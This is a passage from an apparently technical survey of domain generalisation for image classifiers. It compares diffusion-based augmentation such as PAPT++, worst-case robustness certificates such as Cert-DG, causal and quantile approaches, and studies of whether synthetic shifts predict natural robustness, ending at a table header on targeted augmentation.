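PAPT++'s lead over ProMEA on PACS comes entirely from training on sketches, where it scores 82.2% and ProMEA scores 62.5%. The two are level when trained on photographs, and PAPT++ is behind by one point on cartoons and by more than 12 points on art.

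With photographs as the source, PAPT++ scores 61.1%, below AdvST (64.1%) and BiSDG (65.3%), which use fixed transformations. PAPT++ reached 67.8% in an experiment with a much larger $\lambda$ of 0.5, so a generator may be able to beat them, but nobody could have known from photographs alone that this setting would be better.

Results on VLCS are better evidence that generators reach domains that fixed transformations miss, because its domains are all photographs and differ mainly in scenery and viewpoint. PAPT's generated pictures raised average accuracy on VLCS from 62.0% to 73.4%, and the prompt "a photo of a [class]" alone accounted for 6.3 of those 11.4 points. MixStyle, which mixes the feature statistics of different images, did no better than ERM on this dataset.

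### Difficulty or variety?

The ablations of PAPT++ separate the effect of the search for difficulty from that of the method's other components. The guiding classifier is the source-trained ResNet-18 that steers the generator, and the independent classifier is a ResNet-50 not used in generation. The last three columns describe the images generated for PACS.

| Version | PACS | VLCS | Loss, guiding classifier | Loss, independent classifier | Label matches CLIP's |
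|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 46.6% | 62.0% | – | – | – |
| References, no further rounds | 67.5% | 71.4% | 0.76 | 3.76 | 90.3% |
| All rounds, no reward for loss | 72.7% | 72.3% | 0.78 | 6.05 | 93.1% |
| All rounds, no denoising penalty | 70.7% | 71.7% | 0.93 | 7.30 | 61.8% |
| Full PAPT++ | 73.4% | 74.2% | 0.79 | 6.70 | 87.5% |

Rewarding the generator for raising the classifier's loss adds 0.8 points on PACS and 2.0 on VLCS. Without that reward, the method still gets 97% of its total gain on PACS and 84% on VLCS. Removing the penalty on similar references, which is there to encourage variety, reduces the gain by 5.3 points on PACS, much more than removing the reward does. On VLCS, it reduces the gain by 2.2 points, about as much as removing the reward.

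Xu, Cheng and colleagues argue that variety alone is not enough, because the reference pictures are the most varied by a standard measure but give the lowest accuracy of the generated sets. However, the version that uses only the references also lacks the eight rounds of new pictures and further training. The third row of the table is a better comparison because it removes only the reward, and its accuracy is close to that of the full method.

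The search also barely makes the pictures harder for the classifier it attacks, whose loss rises from 0.78 to 0.79. Guessing evenly among seven classes would give a loss of 1.95, so most of the pictures are fairly easy for this classifier. The independent classifier's loss rises more, from 6.05 to 6.70, but that loss was already far above the guessing level before the search. The paper doesn't explain why the two classifiers' losses differ so much.

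Strengthening the search by raising $\lambda$ from 0.002 to 0.5 increased average accuracy on PACS to 75.3% but reduced it on VLCS to 71.3%. Training on strange images may prepare a model well for the cartoons and sketches in PACS but poorly for the photographs in VLCS. The right search strength therefore depends on the target domain, as the right radius did for ADA.

### Computing cost

Xu, Cheng and colleagues compare PAPT++ with other diffusion-based methods, now training on several source domains and testing on the one held out. They report peak memory use for a batch of one image.

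| Method | Peak GPU memory | Trainable parameters | VLCS | TerraIncognita | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 5.8 GB | 23.7 million | 77.0% | 51.3% | 68.6% |
| DomainFusion | 5.5 GB | 23.5 million | 79.2% | 51.1% | 72.4% |
| FDS | 16.0 GB | 883.5 million | 79.8% | – | 71.1% |
| PAPT | 10.5 GB | 23.6 million | 80.8% | 54.3% | 71.2% |
| PAPT++ | 17.7 GB | 23.9 million | 81.5% | 55.2% | 72.4% |

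GUIDE uses a diffusion model's internal features and stores no extra images. Another table in the same paper gives it 78.5% on VLCS. FDS uses feedback to guide its synthesis and trains most of its generator. DomainFusion matches PAPT++ on OfficeHome with less than a third of the memory, but trails it on the other two benchmarks. The generator is needed only in training, so it adds no memory or computation when the classifier is in use. The comparison leaves out training time, which may matter more than memory, since PAPT++ trains its classifier for 160 epochs after the initial stage.

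With several source domains, image generators have a small advantage over methods that need less compute. PAPT averages 69.6% on the five DomainBed datasets, compared with 68.0% for AGFA, which uses Fourier amplitudes, and 69.4% for ERM++ combined with MIRO. Its clearest lead is on DomainNet, where it scores 50.2% and AGFA scores 47.1%.

### Are the hard pictures still what their labels say?

A generator rewarded for increasing loss may draw the wrong object or fill the picture with artefacts. *PAPT++* addresses this mainly with its denoising penalty. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, chose the labelled class for 62% of the pictures without the penalty and 87.5% with it. The penalty also raised accuracy on PACS by 2.8 points.

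The objection holds for an unrestrained search, but the penalty removes much of the problem. CLIP's classification still differs from the label for one picture in eight, compared with one in 14 when there is no reward for difficulty. Some of these are probably recognisable horses in styles that CLIP misclassifies, and others are bad pictures. The paper doesn't report a human check, which would distinguish the two.

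A high loss on the independent classifier doesn't show whether an image is hard or mislabelled either, because any good classifier has a high loss on a guitar labelled "horse". Xu, Cheng and colleagues treat the high loss as a sign that the difficulty is real and not peculiar to one network, but the version with the most doubtful labels also has the highest independent loss, 7.30.

Generated images seem to help even when many of them are bad. Without the penalty, more than a third of the labels are doubtful, but training on the images still raises accuracy on PACS from 46.6% to 70.7%.

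### Has the generator already seen the target?

A generator trained on pictures from the web has almost certainly seen photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of horses. Using it to prepare a classifier for PACS may therefore bring in the supposedly unseen target domains indirectly. (The pretraining of the classifiers themselves raises a similar question.)

PAPT's results fit this explanation. With sketches as the source, photographs like those in the test produced the 39-point gain without any search or unusual styles. The same pictures added only 6 points when the source was photographs.

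The PAPT paper partly addresses this by reporting that the choice of starting styles hardly affects accuracy. Accuracy on PACS was 72.7% when the bank began with watercolour, oil painting and pixelated images, 72.1% with ink drawing, cyber art and realism, and 72.6% with printmaking, line art and pastel. One well-chosen name is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But each set contains something close to a PACS domain, such as oil painting or line art, and the generator can produce the other styles whether or not the bank names them.

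In *Test-Time Modification*, Jadon, Niemeijer and Asano (2025) make the related criticism that generating training domains requires a developer to anticipate the target domains, which may be unlimited in number and which text may not fully describe. They instead use the generator to make each test image resemble the source domain. For example, it turns a night-time street into a sunny one, which an unchanged network then labels. This raised the average score on night scenes from 28.6 to 46.3 mIoU, and accuracy on paintings, toys and other renderings of ImageNet classes from 36.1% to 60.8%. The same objection applies to this method, because the editing models had presumably also seen plenty of night scenes and paintings. Still, the results show how much a generator's existing knowledge can improve performance without any search for a worst case.

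TerraIncognita is a fairer test because the generator, though it has no doubt seen the animals, is much less likely to have seen these four camera sites. With three sites for training and one for testing, PAPT++ averages 55.2% accuracy, compared with 46.1% for ERM. The earlier PAPT paper lists a method called SMOS at 55.4%, although *PAPT++* calls its own result the best. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 69.6% at one site and from 35.7% to 50.6% at another, but fell from 56.9% to 52.7% at a third. Generated pictures can therefore help with places the generator has probably never seen, though less reliably than with styles it knows. None of these papers runs a more direct test, which would be to repeat the PACS experiment with a generator trained without any sketches.

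## Can a worst-case domain measure a model's robustness?

An adversary that finds hard domains for training can also test a finished model. The model's highest loss over the adversary's ambiguity set is an upper bound on its loss in every domain in that set, and calculating it requires no target data. But the bound holds only if the search finds the true maximum, and it is informative only if the set contains the real target and few domains that are far worse.

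### The highest loss within a given distance

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, proposed a test of this kind called Cert-DG. It draws a ball of radius $\rho$ around the source in the feature space of a trained network, and calculates the highest expected loss of any distribution in the ball. Like ADA, it searches separately for each example, in this case for the features $z$ that maximise

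$$\ell(Wz+b,\,y_0)-\gamma\lVert z-z_0\rVert_2^2$$

Here $z_0$ and $y_0$ are the features and label of a source image, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights and offsets of the last layer. The radius limits the square root of the average squared movement.

Unlike ADA, Cert-DG fixes the radius and adjusts the penalty weight $\gamma$, raising it whenever the examples have moved too far on average. It also changes the features directly instead of the pixels, which makes the search much easier because only the last layer lies between the features and the loss. Certifying a model at one radius with 1,000 examples takes about a minute on a GPU.

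Distances in feature space have no natural scale, because one network's features may be ten times as large as another's. Mehra and colleagues therefore define a unit of distance for each network. They move each source example to the nearest point in feature space that the network misclassifies, and count the distance from the source distribution to the resulting distribution as 1.

Suppose four examples of horses lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from their nearest misclassified points. The squared distances average 7.5, so one unit, the root mean square distance, is $\sqrt{7.5}\approx2.74$. If the adversary may move the examples by an average squared distance of 1.25, the squared distances it uses can total 5. It uses 1 on the first example and 4 on the second, and the network misclassifies half of the examples. This radius is $\sqrt{1.25}\approx1.12$, or 0.41 units. At a radius of one unit,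 the adversary can move all four examples to misclassified points. Because the unit is computed from each model's own distances, every model's worst-case accuracy is zero at that radius.

### What the certificate guarantees

If the search succeeds, no distribution inside the ball has a higher expected loss than the certified one. Several conditions limit how far this result applies to a real target.

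The true maximum loss is an upper limit, but the search may find a lower value. As with ADA, gradient ascent is guaranteed to find the maximum of the usual cross-entropy loss only when $\gamma$ is large enough. Otherwise, the result is only an estimate. Certifying accuracy instead of loss requires the distance to the nearest misclassified point. Mehra and colleagues find this distance with a standard attack, though simple geometry would give it exactly because the last layer is linear.

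The opposite error is also possible, since the worst distribution in feature space may not correspond to any images. Mehra and colleagues checked this on rotated digits by searching over pixels while still measuring distance between features. They found a similar worst-case loss, so some arrangement of pixels does produce nearly the same loss, but the test doesn't show that this arrangement looks like a digit.

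Applying the guarantee to a particular target also requires knowing its distance from the source, which takes labelled target data to measure. Even with that data, distances in many dimensions are hard to estimate. *Concave Certificates* (2026) notes that the radius needed to cover the distribution behind a sample of $N$ examples shrinks only as $N^{-1/n}$ in $n$ dimensions. Mehra and colleagues reduced their photograph features to 128 dimensions for this reason, but at that rate, halving the radius would still take $2^{128}$ times as much data. As in ADA, changing a label also has infinite cost, so a target with different class proportions is infinitely far away. Taken literally, this means the certificate doesn't apply to a hospital where tumours are more common than in the source.

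Measuring distance in pixel space would avoid some of these problems but give useless limits. Networks trained on digits rotated by 0 to 60 degrees were about 95% accurate on digits rotated by 75 degrees, even though those digits were about five units away in pixel space.

### Equal distance, unequal accuracy

Mehra and colleagues found that domains at about the same distance from the source are not equally hard, which limits how well a certificate based on distance can predict performance. They trained networks on the cartoons and sketches in PACS and tested them on art, photographs and artificially corrupted images. Art and photographs were at similar distances from the source, but accuracy on them differed by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy on corrupted images at similar distances varied by 5 to 7 points.

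One of these networks, which used the domain-adversarial method G2DM, was 75% to 90% accurate on domains about 1.2 units away. The worst-case accuracy at that distance is zero, so the certificate could not have distinguished this network from a useless one.

Mehra and colleagues conclude that a few benchmark datasets are a poor guide to other domains, and that a worst-case measure should supplement them. The first conclusion follows from their results, but the second needs more support, because their certified losses didn't predict which network would do better on the benchmarks. They compared G2DM with Wasserstein matching, which reduces the Wasserstein distance between the source domains. On art, G2DM had a worse certified loss than Wasserstein matching (11.57 against 2.63) but higher accuracy (75.7% against 73.2%). The network with the worse certified loss was also more accurate on digits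 rotated by 30 and by 45 degrees. The network with the better certified loss was more accurate only on photographs.

Part of the difference may come from confidence. Doubling the weights and offsets of the last layer doesn't change any predictions or the unit of distance. But it raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02 when there are two classes and the wrong one leads by 2. A network can therefore have a high certified loss because it is confident, even if its decision boundaries are no closer to the data. Certifying the error rate would avoid this, but the main comparisons use cross-entropy.

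### Training for a better certificate

Mehra and colleagues also train networks to lower the certified loss, with a method called DR-DG. For each batch, it moves the source features to the positions within a chosen radius where the loss is highest. It then updates the network to reduce both that loss and the objective of an existing method, such as Wasserstein matching. On PACS, this added about three seconds per pass through the data.

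The table shows results for Wasserstein matching with and without DR-DG. The certified loss is the highest loss at the target's distance from the source.

| Target | DR-DG radius | Accuracy | Loss on the target | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 45° | – | 65.59% | 1.21 | 3.76 |
| Digits rotated by 45° | 1 unit | 54.26% | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| Photographs | – | 91.55% | 0.35 | 2.14 |
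| Photographs | 0.75 units | 89.41% | 0.48 | 1.27 |
| Art | – | 73.24% | 0.82 | 2.63 |
| Art | 0.75 units | 74.23% | 0.88 | 1.53 |

DR-DG cut the certified loss by about 40% to 50% for all three targets, but the loss on the targets themselves rose. Accuracy fell by more than 11 points on the rotated digits and by only about two points on photographs, where DR-DG used its largest radius. On art, accuracy rose by one point.

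The gain on art is weak evidence of better generalisation. Smaller radii lowered accuracy on art to 71.48% and 69.58%. With G2DM in place of Wasserstein matching, the largest radius lowered it from 75.68% to 70.65%. The main results cover 24 combinations of two methods, three radii and four targets, and accuracy rose in only one.

Mehra and colleagues consider the smaller gap between actual and certified loss an improvement in itself, because performance on one target then better predicts performance on others at the same distance. For a system that must never fail badly, that assurance could justify a drop in average accuracy. But DR-DG may lower the certified loss partly by making the network less confident. On the rotated digits, accuracy fell sharply while the actual loss rose only from 1.21 to 1.36, which is consistent with this. Rosenfeld and Garg's test was similarly less reliable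 for domain-adversarial networks.

### A worst case limited by causes

A ball contains every change up to a given size, including many that could never happen. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) instead limit the set by how the data are generated. Their method starts from a causal graph, which shows the direct causes of each variable. Each variable's value is a function of its direct causes and random noise. The user marks the variables whose function or noise might differ in the target domain. The ambiguity set then contains every target domain consistent with the graph, the marks and the source data. *Partial transportability* is the problem of finding an upper limit on a classifier's error across that set.

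With a few discrete variables, the search can be exact. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are each 0 or 1 and $X$ influences $Y$. There are four rules for obtaining $Y$ from $X$: always 0, always 1, the same as $X$, or the opposite. Pairing each rule with each value of $X$ gives eight combinations, and their probabilities describe a domain completely. The error and the constraints are linear in these probabilities, so finding the worst target domain is a linear programme.

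For larger problems, an algorithm called Neural-TR represents each unknown mechanism with a neural network. Domains share a network's parameters wherever the graph implies that they share the mechanism. Training fits the source data while changing the target's free mechanisms to raise the classifier's error. If the target shares a group of mechanisms with a source, Neural-TR learns the group from that source and then holds it fixed.

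In the simplest example with several classifiers, the label is 1 if an odd number of its ten binary causes are 1, but a hidden factor $U$ reverses it 20% of the time. A variable $W$ records whether $U$ has reversed the label, and noise flips this record 1% of the time in the first source and 2% in the second. $Z$ copies the label 90% of the time and copies $W$ otherwise. Only the mechanisms for the causes and for $W$ may change in the target.

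Classifier A counts the causes and uses $W$ to correct for the reversals. B uses only the causes, and C repeats $Z$. The source error rates below follow from these rules, and the published simulations differ from those rates by up to two points.

| Classifier | Wrong when | First source | Second source | Worst target found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: causes and $W$ | Noise flips $W$ | 1% | 2% | 90% |
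| B: causes only | $U$ reverses the label | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| C: $Z$ only | $Z$ copies $W$, and $W$ differs from the label | 4.5% | 5% | About 5% |

Ordinary training would choose A, which is almost perfect on both sources. But A is wrong exactly when noise flips $W$, and the graph allows the noise to change. Neural-TR found a target in which A was wrong 90% of the time. B is safe but inaccurate. C is the best in the worst case, even though $Z$ is an effect of the label rather than a cause, because the noise in $Z$ is the same in every domain, which limits how much a change in $W$ can harm C.

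The rules seem to allow even worse targets. If noise flipped $W$ every time, A would always be wrong. If all ten causes were also 0, $W$ would always differ from the label and C would be wrong 10% of the time. Neural-TR therefore seems not to have found the maximum error for either classifier, although their ranking stays the same. Its guarantee assumes unlimited source data and, like Cert-DG's, a successful search.

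Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested Neural-TR on a version of Coloured MNIST in which colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. In the graph, the link between label and colour may change. In the worst target, a network trained by ERM was wrong about 95% of the time, and one trained to minimise the higher of the two source losses was wrong about 90% of the time. A network given only grey digits was wrong 25% of the time.

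They then used Neural-TR as an adversary in training, a method called Causal Robust Optimisation (CRO). Neural-TR first found a target domain where green almost always meant a digit of five or more, and the retrained classifier learned to use colour. It next found a target with the colours reversed. After training on both targets, the classifier could no longer rely on colour, and its worst-case error fell to about 25%. AGFA had failed on a similar task, but CRO had the advantage of using the graph, which showed that colour was unreliable.

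A worst-case target in this framework can be very far from every source by any ordinary measure of distance, since reversing one mechanism can change the data completely. Cert-DG would exclude such a target for its distance alone, but this framework doesn't. However, Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a known causal graph, which is hard to specify for images and text. Coloured MNIST avoids this difficulty because its designers chose the colours themselves, but nobody has a comparable graph of how an artist turns a horse into a sketch.

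### Guarding against most domains

Worst cases may be too pessimistic even when the set is right, because they can be extremely rare. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that training for them gives over-cautious models, and that a model should instead do well on most domains. They assume that the source and target domains are random draws from one population, such as all the hospitals in a country. If $R^e(f)$ is the expected loss of model $f$ in domain $e$, *quantile risk minimisation* (QRM) solves

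$$\min_{f,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr_e\big[R^e(f)\le t\big]\ge\alpha$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, the objective is to minimise the loss level that the model stays at or below on 90% of domains. With $\alpha=1$, this becomes the worst-case problem again, except that it ignores domains with zero probability.

Suppose model A has a 5% error in nine hospitals out of ten and a 40% error in the tenth, while model B has a 15% error in all ten. B ranks higher under the worst-case rule, but A ranks higher under QRM with $\alpha=0.9$, because its error is at most 5% in 90% of hospitals. A also has the lower average error, at 8.5%. Whether A is the better choice depends on how much harm a 40% error would do in the tenth hospital.

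In practice, only a limited number of domains are available, so *empirical quantile risk minimisation* (EQRM) calculates the model's loss on each source domain and fits a smooth curve to the distribution of losses. The curve extends beyond the largest observed loss, which allows for domains worse than any source domain. Training then reduces the $\alpha$-quantile of the curve. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this favours models whose loss is the same in every domain.

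### Results across many domains

Eastwood and colleagues tested EQRM on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from camera traps, with each camera counted as a domain. They used 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. The table shows the average loss over the test cameras, the loss that 90% of them did not exceed, and the highest loss.

| Training | Average | 90% of cameras | Worst camera |
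|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.50$ | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.90$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training for the 90% level gave the lowest loss at that level, and training for the 99% level gave the lowest loss on the worst camera. EQRM also had a lower average loss than ERM, which is surprising because ERM is trained to minimise average loss. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras were harder than the training ones. If the second explanation is right, EQRM helped on its main benchmark even though the assumption behind it doesn't hold there.

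On a molecule dataset with more than 40,000 test domains, ERM had a slightly lower average loss than EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$ (0.051 against 0.053), but its highest loss was more than twice as large (16.04 against 7.16). These domains contain fewer than four molecules on average, so the highest loss may depend on one or two unusual molecules.

The five DomainBed datasets have four or six domains each, too few to compare quantiles. EQRM averaged 64.1% accuracy on these datasets, compared with 63.3% for ERM and 64.6% for CORAL. If a model fails on 10% of all domains, the chance that three random source domains include none of them is $0.9^3$, or 73%. It takes 29 domains to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

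That calculation is for a single fixed model. Choosing among many models takes more domains, because some models will do well on the observed domains by luck. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) studies how many are needed to keep the error below a given level on almost every domain. The answer depends on a measure of how flexibly the models' failures can vary from domain to domain. *Rural Readiness* uses the same measure to connect the two points of view. It shows that if even the worst model in a group of acceptable models does well on most of the observed domains, it should also do well on a new domain from the same population.

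### Which assumptions are easier to defend?

All three approaches replace the unanswerable question of how a model will do on any possible domain with a narrower one.

| | Cert-DG | Neural-TR | EQRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | Any distribution within a given distance in feature space | Any domain consistent with the source data and causal graph | A new draw from the population that supplied the sources |
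| What the user must know | How far away the target is | The causal graph and which mechanisms may change | That the source domains are a fair sample |
| Source domains needed | One | One or more | Many |
| Result | Highest loss | Highest error | Loss that a chosen share of domains stay within |

Eastwood and colleagues argue that assumptions about the kind of shift are hard to justify and impossible to test when nobody knows what causes the shift. They assume instead that domains are random draws from one population, which developers can make more plausible by how they collect data. They suggest choosing 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data with the desired $\alpha$, and then using the model in all US hospitals. The assumption is also common in current theory. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) makes it too, but limits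 the average error over domains instead of a quantile.

Random sampling doesn't help with hospitals that open later or change their equipment, as Eastwood and colleagues partly acknowledge. The guarantee also doesn't specify which domains make up the remaining 10%. If they were all small rural hospitals, the model could meet its target while failing the same group of patients every time. A worst-case measure would count that failure if its set of domains included those hospitals.

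None of the three gives a useful figure in advance for a model trained only on photographs and intended for sketches. The distance to the sketches is unknown, no causal graph describes the pixels, and a single source domain cannot show how domains vary. The 243 camera traps are a much better case because a developer can hold some of them back and find the level that the model's loss stays within on 90% of those cameras. That figure estimates the loss at new sites if people choose them in the same way.

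## Does robustness to synthetic shifts carry over to real ones?

A *synthetic shift* comes from modifying or generating images, and a *natural shift* is a difference between sets of unmodified real images. Training against synthetic shifts has made models more robust to natural ones mainly when the synthetic changes resembled the real differences. Otherwise, it has often helped little or not at all. Most of the evidence concerns noise, blur and adversarial examples, and much less concerns worst-case domains.

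### Robustness and ordinary accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of two classifiers. The first is right on 80% of ordinary test images and 75% of shifted ones, and the second on 90% and 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points from ordinary to shifted images, while the first's drops by 5. The second's lead comes from being a better classifier in general, and anyone who ranked the two by accuracy under shift would mistake this lead for robustness.

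To separate the two, Taori and colleagues plot accuracy under shift against ordinary accuracy for many classifiers trained without any special method. The points lie close to a line once both accuracies are on a logit scale, which stretches out values near 0% and 100%. This trend, $\beta$, predicts a classifier's accuracy under shift from its ordinary accuracy. *Effective robustness* is the amount by which a classifier $f$ exceeds the prediction:

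$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is ordinary accuracy and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy under shift. If the trend predicts 70% for the first classifier and 80% for the second, their effective robustness is +5 and −4 points.

A training method can raise effective robustness and still make a classifier worse, because ordinary accuracy may fall so far that accuracy under shift falls too. *Relative robustness* therefore compares a classifier $f'$ trained with the method to the same classifier $f$ trained without it:

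$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Suppose the first classifier was made by applying a robustness method to another classifier that scored 88% and 78%. Its relative robustness would then be −3 points, even though its effective robustness is positive. A useful method must make both positive.

Most published gains in domain generalisation, such as AGFA's over ERM on PACS, are gains in relative robustness. Papers usually report accuracy only on the held-out domain, so readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from the classifier being better overall.

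### 204 models in 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Their synthetic shifts included restyled images, adversarial examples and 38 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and artificial fog. Their seven natural shifts included ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and ImageNetV2, a test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

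Robustness to the synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of robustness to the natural ones. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation between models, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Among standard models, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped with several natural shifts, and it didn't always help. At best, it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

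Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur correlated more strongly with robustness to the natural dataset shifts than robustness to some other corruptions did. But models trained on brightened or blurred images had no substantial effective robustness to those shifts, so a synthetic change can be a useful test even if it isn't useful for training.

Video was a partial exception. Taori and colleagues tested each model on single frames and then on whichever neighbouring frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. These models were trained to withstand tiny changes to an image, and neighbouring frames also differ by small changes. But the training also reduced their accuracy in general. For ResNet-50 models, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on the first dataset and −0.7 on the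 second, so ordinary training was still more accurate on the difficult frames.

ImageNet-A, another natural test set, consists of web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks with lower ordinary accuracy than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, but above that level each additional point of ordinary accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The photographs are therefore hard mainly for the network used to select them and for weaker ones. A worst-case domain made by attacking one model is also hard for that model by construction, but it may not be hard for others.

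The study applies only in part to worst-case domain synthesis. None of its 204 models was trained with domain generalisation methods or DRO, as Taori and colleagues point out. The adversarial training it covers makes only tiny changes to images, whereas AGFA and PAPT++ can change their style. ImageNetV2 is also a much subtler shift than the one from photographs to sketches. The results refute the general assumption that robustness to synthetic shifts implies robustness to natural ones, but they don't show that larger synthetic shifts fail to help.

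Larger changes of style gave better results even then. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested existing methods on four new datasets of natural shifts and found that gains on artificial benchmarks can carry over to real changes in texture and local image statistics, but not to changes such as a new geographic location. One of the datasets, ImageNet-R, contains paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. In Taori and colleagues' analysis of ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

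### Can a better choice of corruptions predict natural robustness?

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, suspected that the usual sets of corruptions were badly composed. For example, a set with three kinds of noise and one colour change mostly measures robustness to noise. They measured how much training on each of 40 corruptions improved robustness to each of the others. They then sorted corruptions with similar patterns of improvement into six groups, including blurs, colour distortions, changes of lighting and spatial changes such as rotation.

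They then built thousands of test sets from these groups and compared 21 models on them and on five natural test sets. With six corruptions per set, the average correlation between synthetic and natural results was 0.668 when the corruptions came from two groups and 0.716 when they came from all six. The correlation was also higher for larger sets and for sets with equal numbers from each group. The table compares their best design, three corruptions from each group, with ImageNet-C, the standard set of 15 corruptions.

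| Natural test set | Correlation with ImageNet-C | Correlation with balanced sets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys, sculptures) | 0.565 | 0.707 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.641 | 0.725 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.796 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| Mean | 0.702 | 0.748 |

The balanced sets better predicted robustness to renditions and sketches, where many image features change at once, but were worse for ImageNetV2. Laugros and colleagues do not explain this difference.

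Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of 0.857 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, whereas Taori and colleagues found 0.24 for corruptions. The two studies used different models and, more importantly, different measures. Laugros and colleagues measured the raw drop in accuracy, without subtracting the drop that ordinary accuracy predicts. They state that their models' ordinary accuracies were comparable, but the models range from a ResNet-18 to a much larger ResNeXt-101 pretrained on extra data. If better classifiers lose less accuracy on both test sets, the drops will be correlated even when no model has any effective robustness. This would also explain why the correlation is highest on ImageNetV2, where ordinary accuracy is the best predictor. The study by Laugros and colleagues therefore supports testing on varied corruptions, but it doesn't overturn Taori and colleagues' 2020 result.

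### Generated shifts with adjustable strength

Image generators can produce shifts that look more natural than blur or noise. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, use Stable Diffusion to put objects in snow, fog or sandstorms and to redraw them as cartoons, tattoos or sculptures, at a chosen strength. For each class and shift, they train a small set of extra weights $\Delta$ and add a multiple of it to the generator's original weights $\theta$:

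$$\theta_s=\theta+s\,\Delta$$

At $s=0$ the generator draws an ordinary ostrich, and as $s$ rises to 2.5 the ostrich disappears into heavier snow. The extra weights are active only for the last 75% of the denoising steps, after the layout has formed, so the ostrich keeps roughly the same place and shape. A filter discards images that no longer show the right class. On human-labelled images, it caught 88% of the bad ones and wrongly rejected 12% of the good ones.

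Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on the benchmark, which covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Which classifier did best depended on the severity of the shift. The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers, averaged over all the shifts.

| Classifier | $s=0$ | $s=1$ | $s=1.5$ | $s=2$ | $s=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
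| DeiT3-H, a transformer | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% | 81% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% |

ConvNeXt-B is the best of the three models on unshifted pictures and the worst at the highest severity. CLIP may have an unfair advantage because the filter partly uses it to decide which pictures to keep, but the other two models, which the filter doesn't use, also change places. The order of models also changes within single shifts, such as painting style. An adversary that searches at one fixed distance from the source could therefore favour a model that does worse at another distance.

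Generated snow still differs from real snow. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a set of real photographs with labels for individual kinds of weather, and tested it on generated versions of the same shifts. Accuracy stayed near 95% up to a severity of 1.5 and then fell, but at every severity it was higher than on the real bad-weather photographs. They think the real photographs also differ in quality, size and noise. If so, a generator that changes only the weather would underestimate the effect of a real shift, in which other properties usually change too.

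They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal parts generated pictures and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 37.6% on ImageNet-R but fell from 80.2% to 78.1% on ImageNet itself. Its relative robustness is 10.2 points, and its gain in effective robustness should be larger, since the trend predicts lower accuracy under shift for a model with lower ordinary accuracy.

Synthetic training clearly helps on real images here, but Dünkel and colleagues chose eight of the 14 shifts with ImageNet-R in mind. Cartoons, paintings, sculptures and tattoos appear in both. They also didn't fine-tune a network on unshifted generated pictures, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the shifts and how much from having more pictures.

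### Targeted augmentation

Designers who know which features differ between real domains can randomise exactly those features. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, divide the features that vary between domains into useful and useless ones. In camera-trap photographs, the arrangement of trees behind an animal doesn't help identify it at a new site, but the type of habitat does, because it limits which species are likely to be there. Guatemalan forests, for example, have no wild elephants. Their *targeted augmentation* randomises the useless features and preserves the useful ones.

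The method for iWildCam, a dataset of camera-trap photos, cuts out each animal and pastes it onto a background from another training camera that has recorded the same species. The method for the hospital slides in Camelyon17 varies the colours of the two stains and leaves the shapes of the cells alone. The method for BirdCalls, a dataset of recordings from different microphones, pastes each call onto another recording from the same region and varies the volume settings. None of these methods uses data from the target domains.

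| Dataset | No augmentation | Best general method | Backgrounds from anywhere | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
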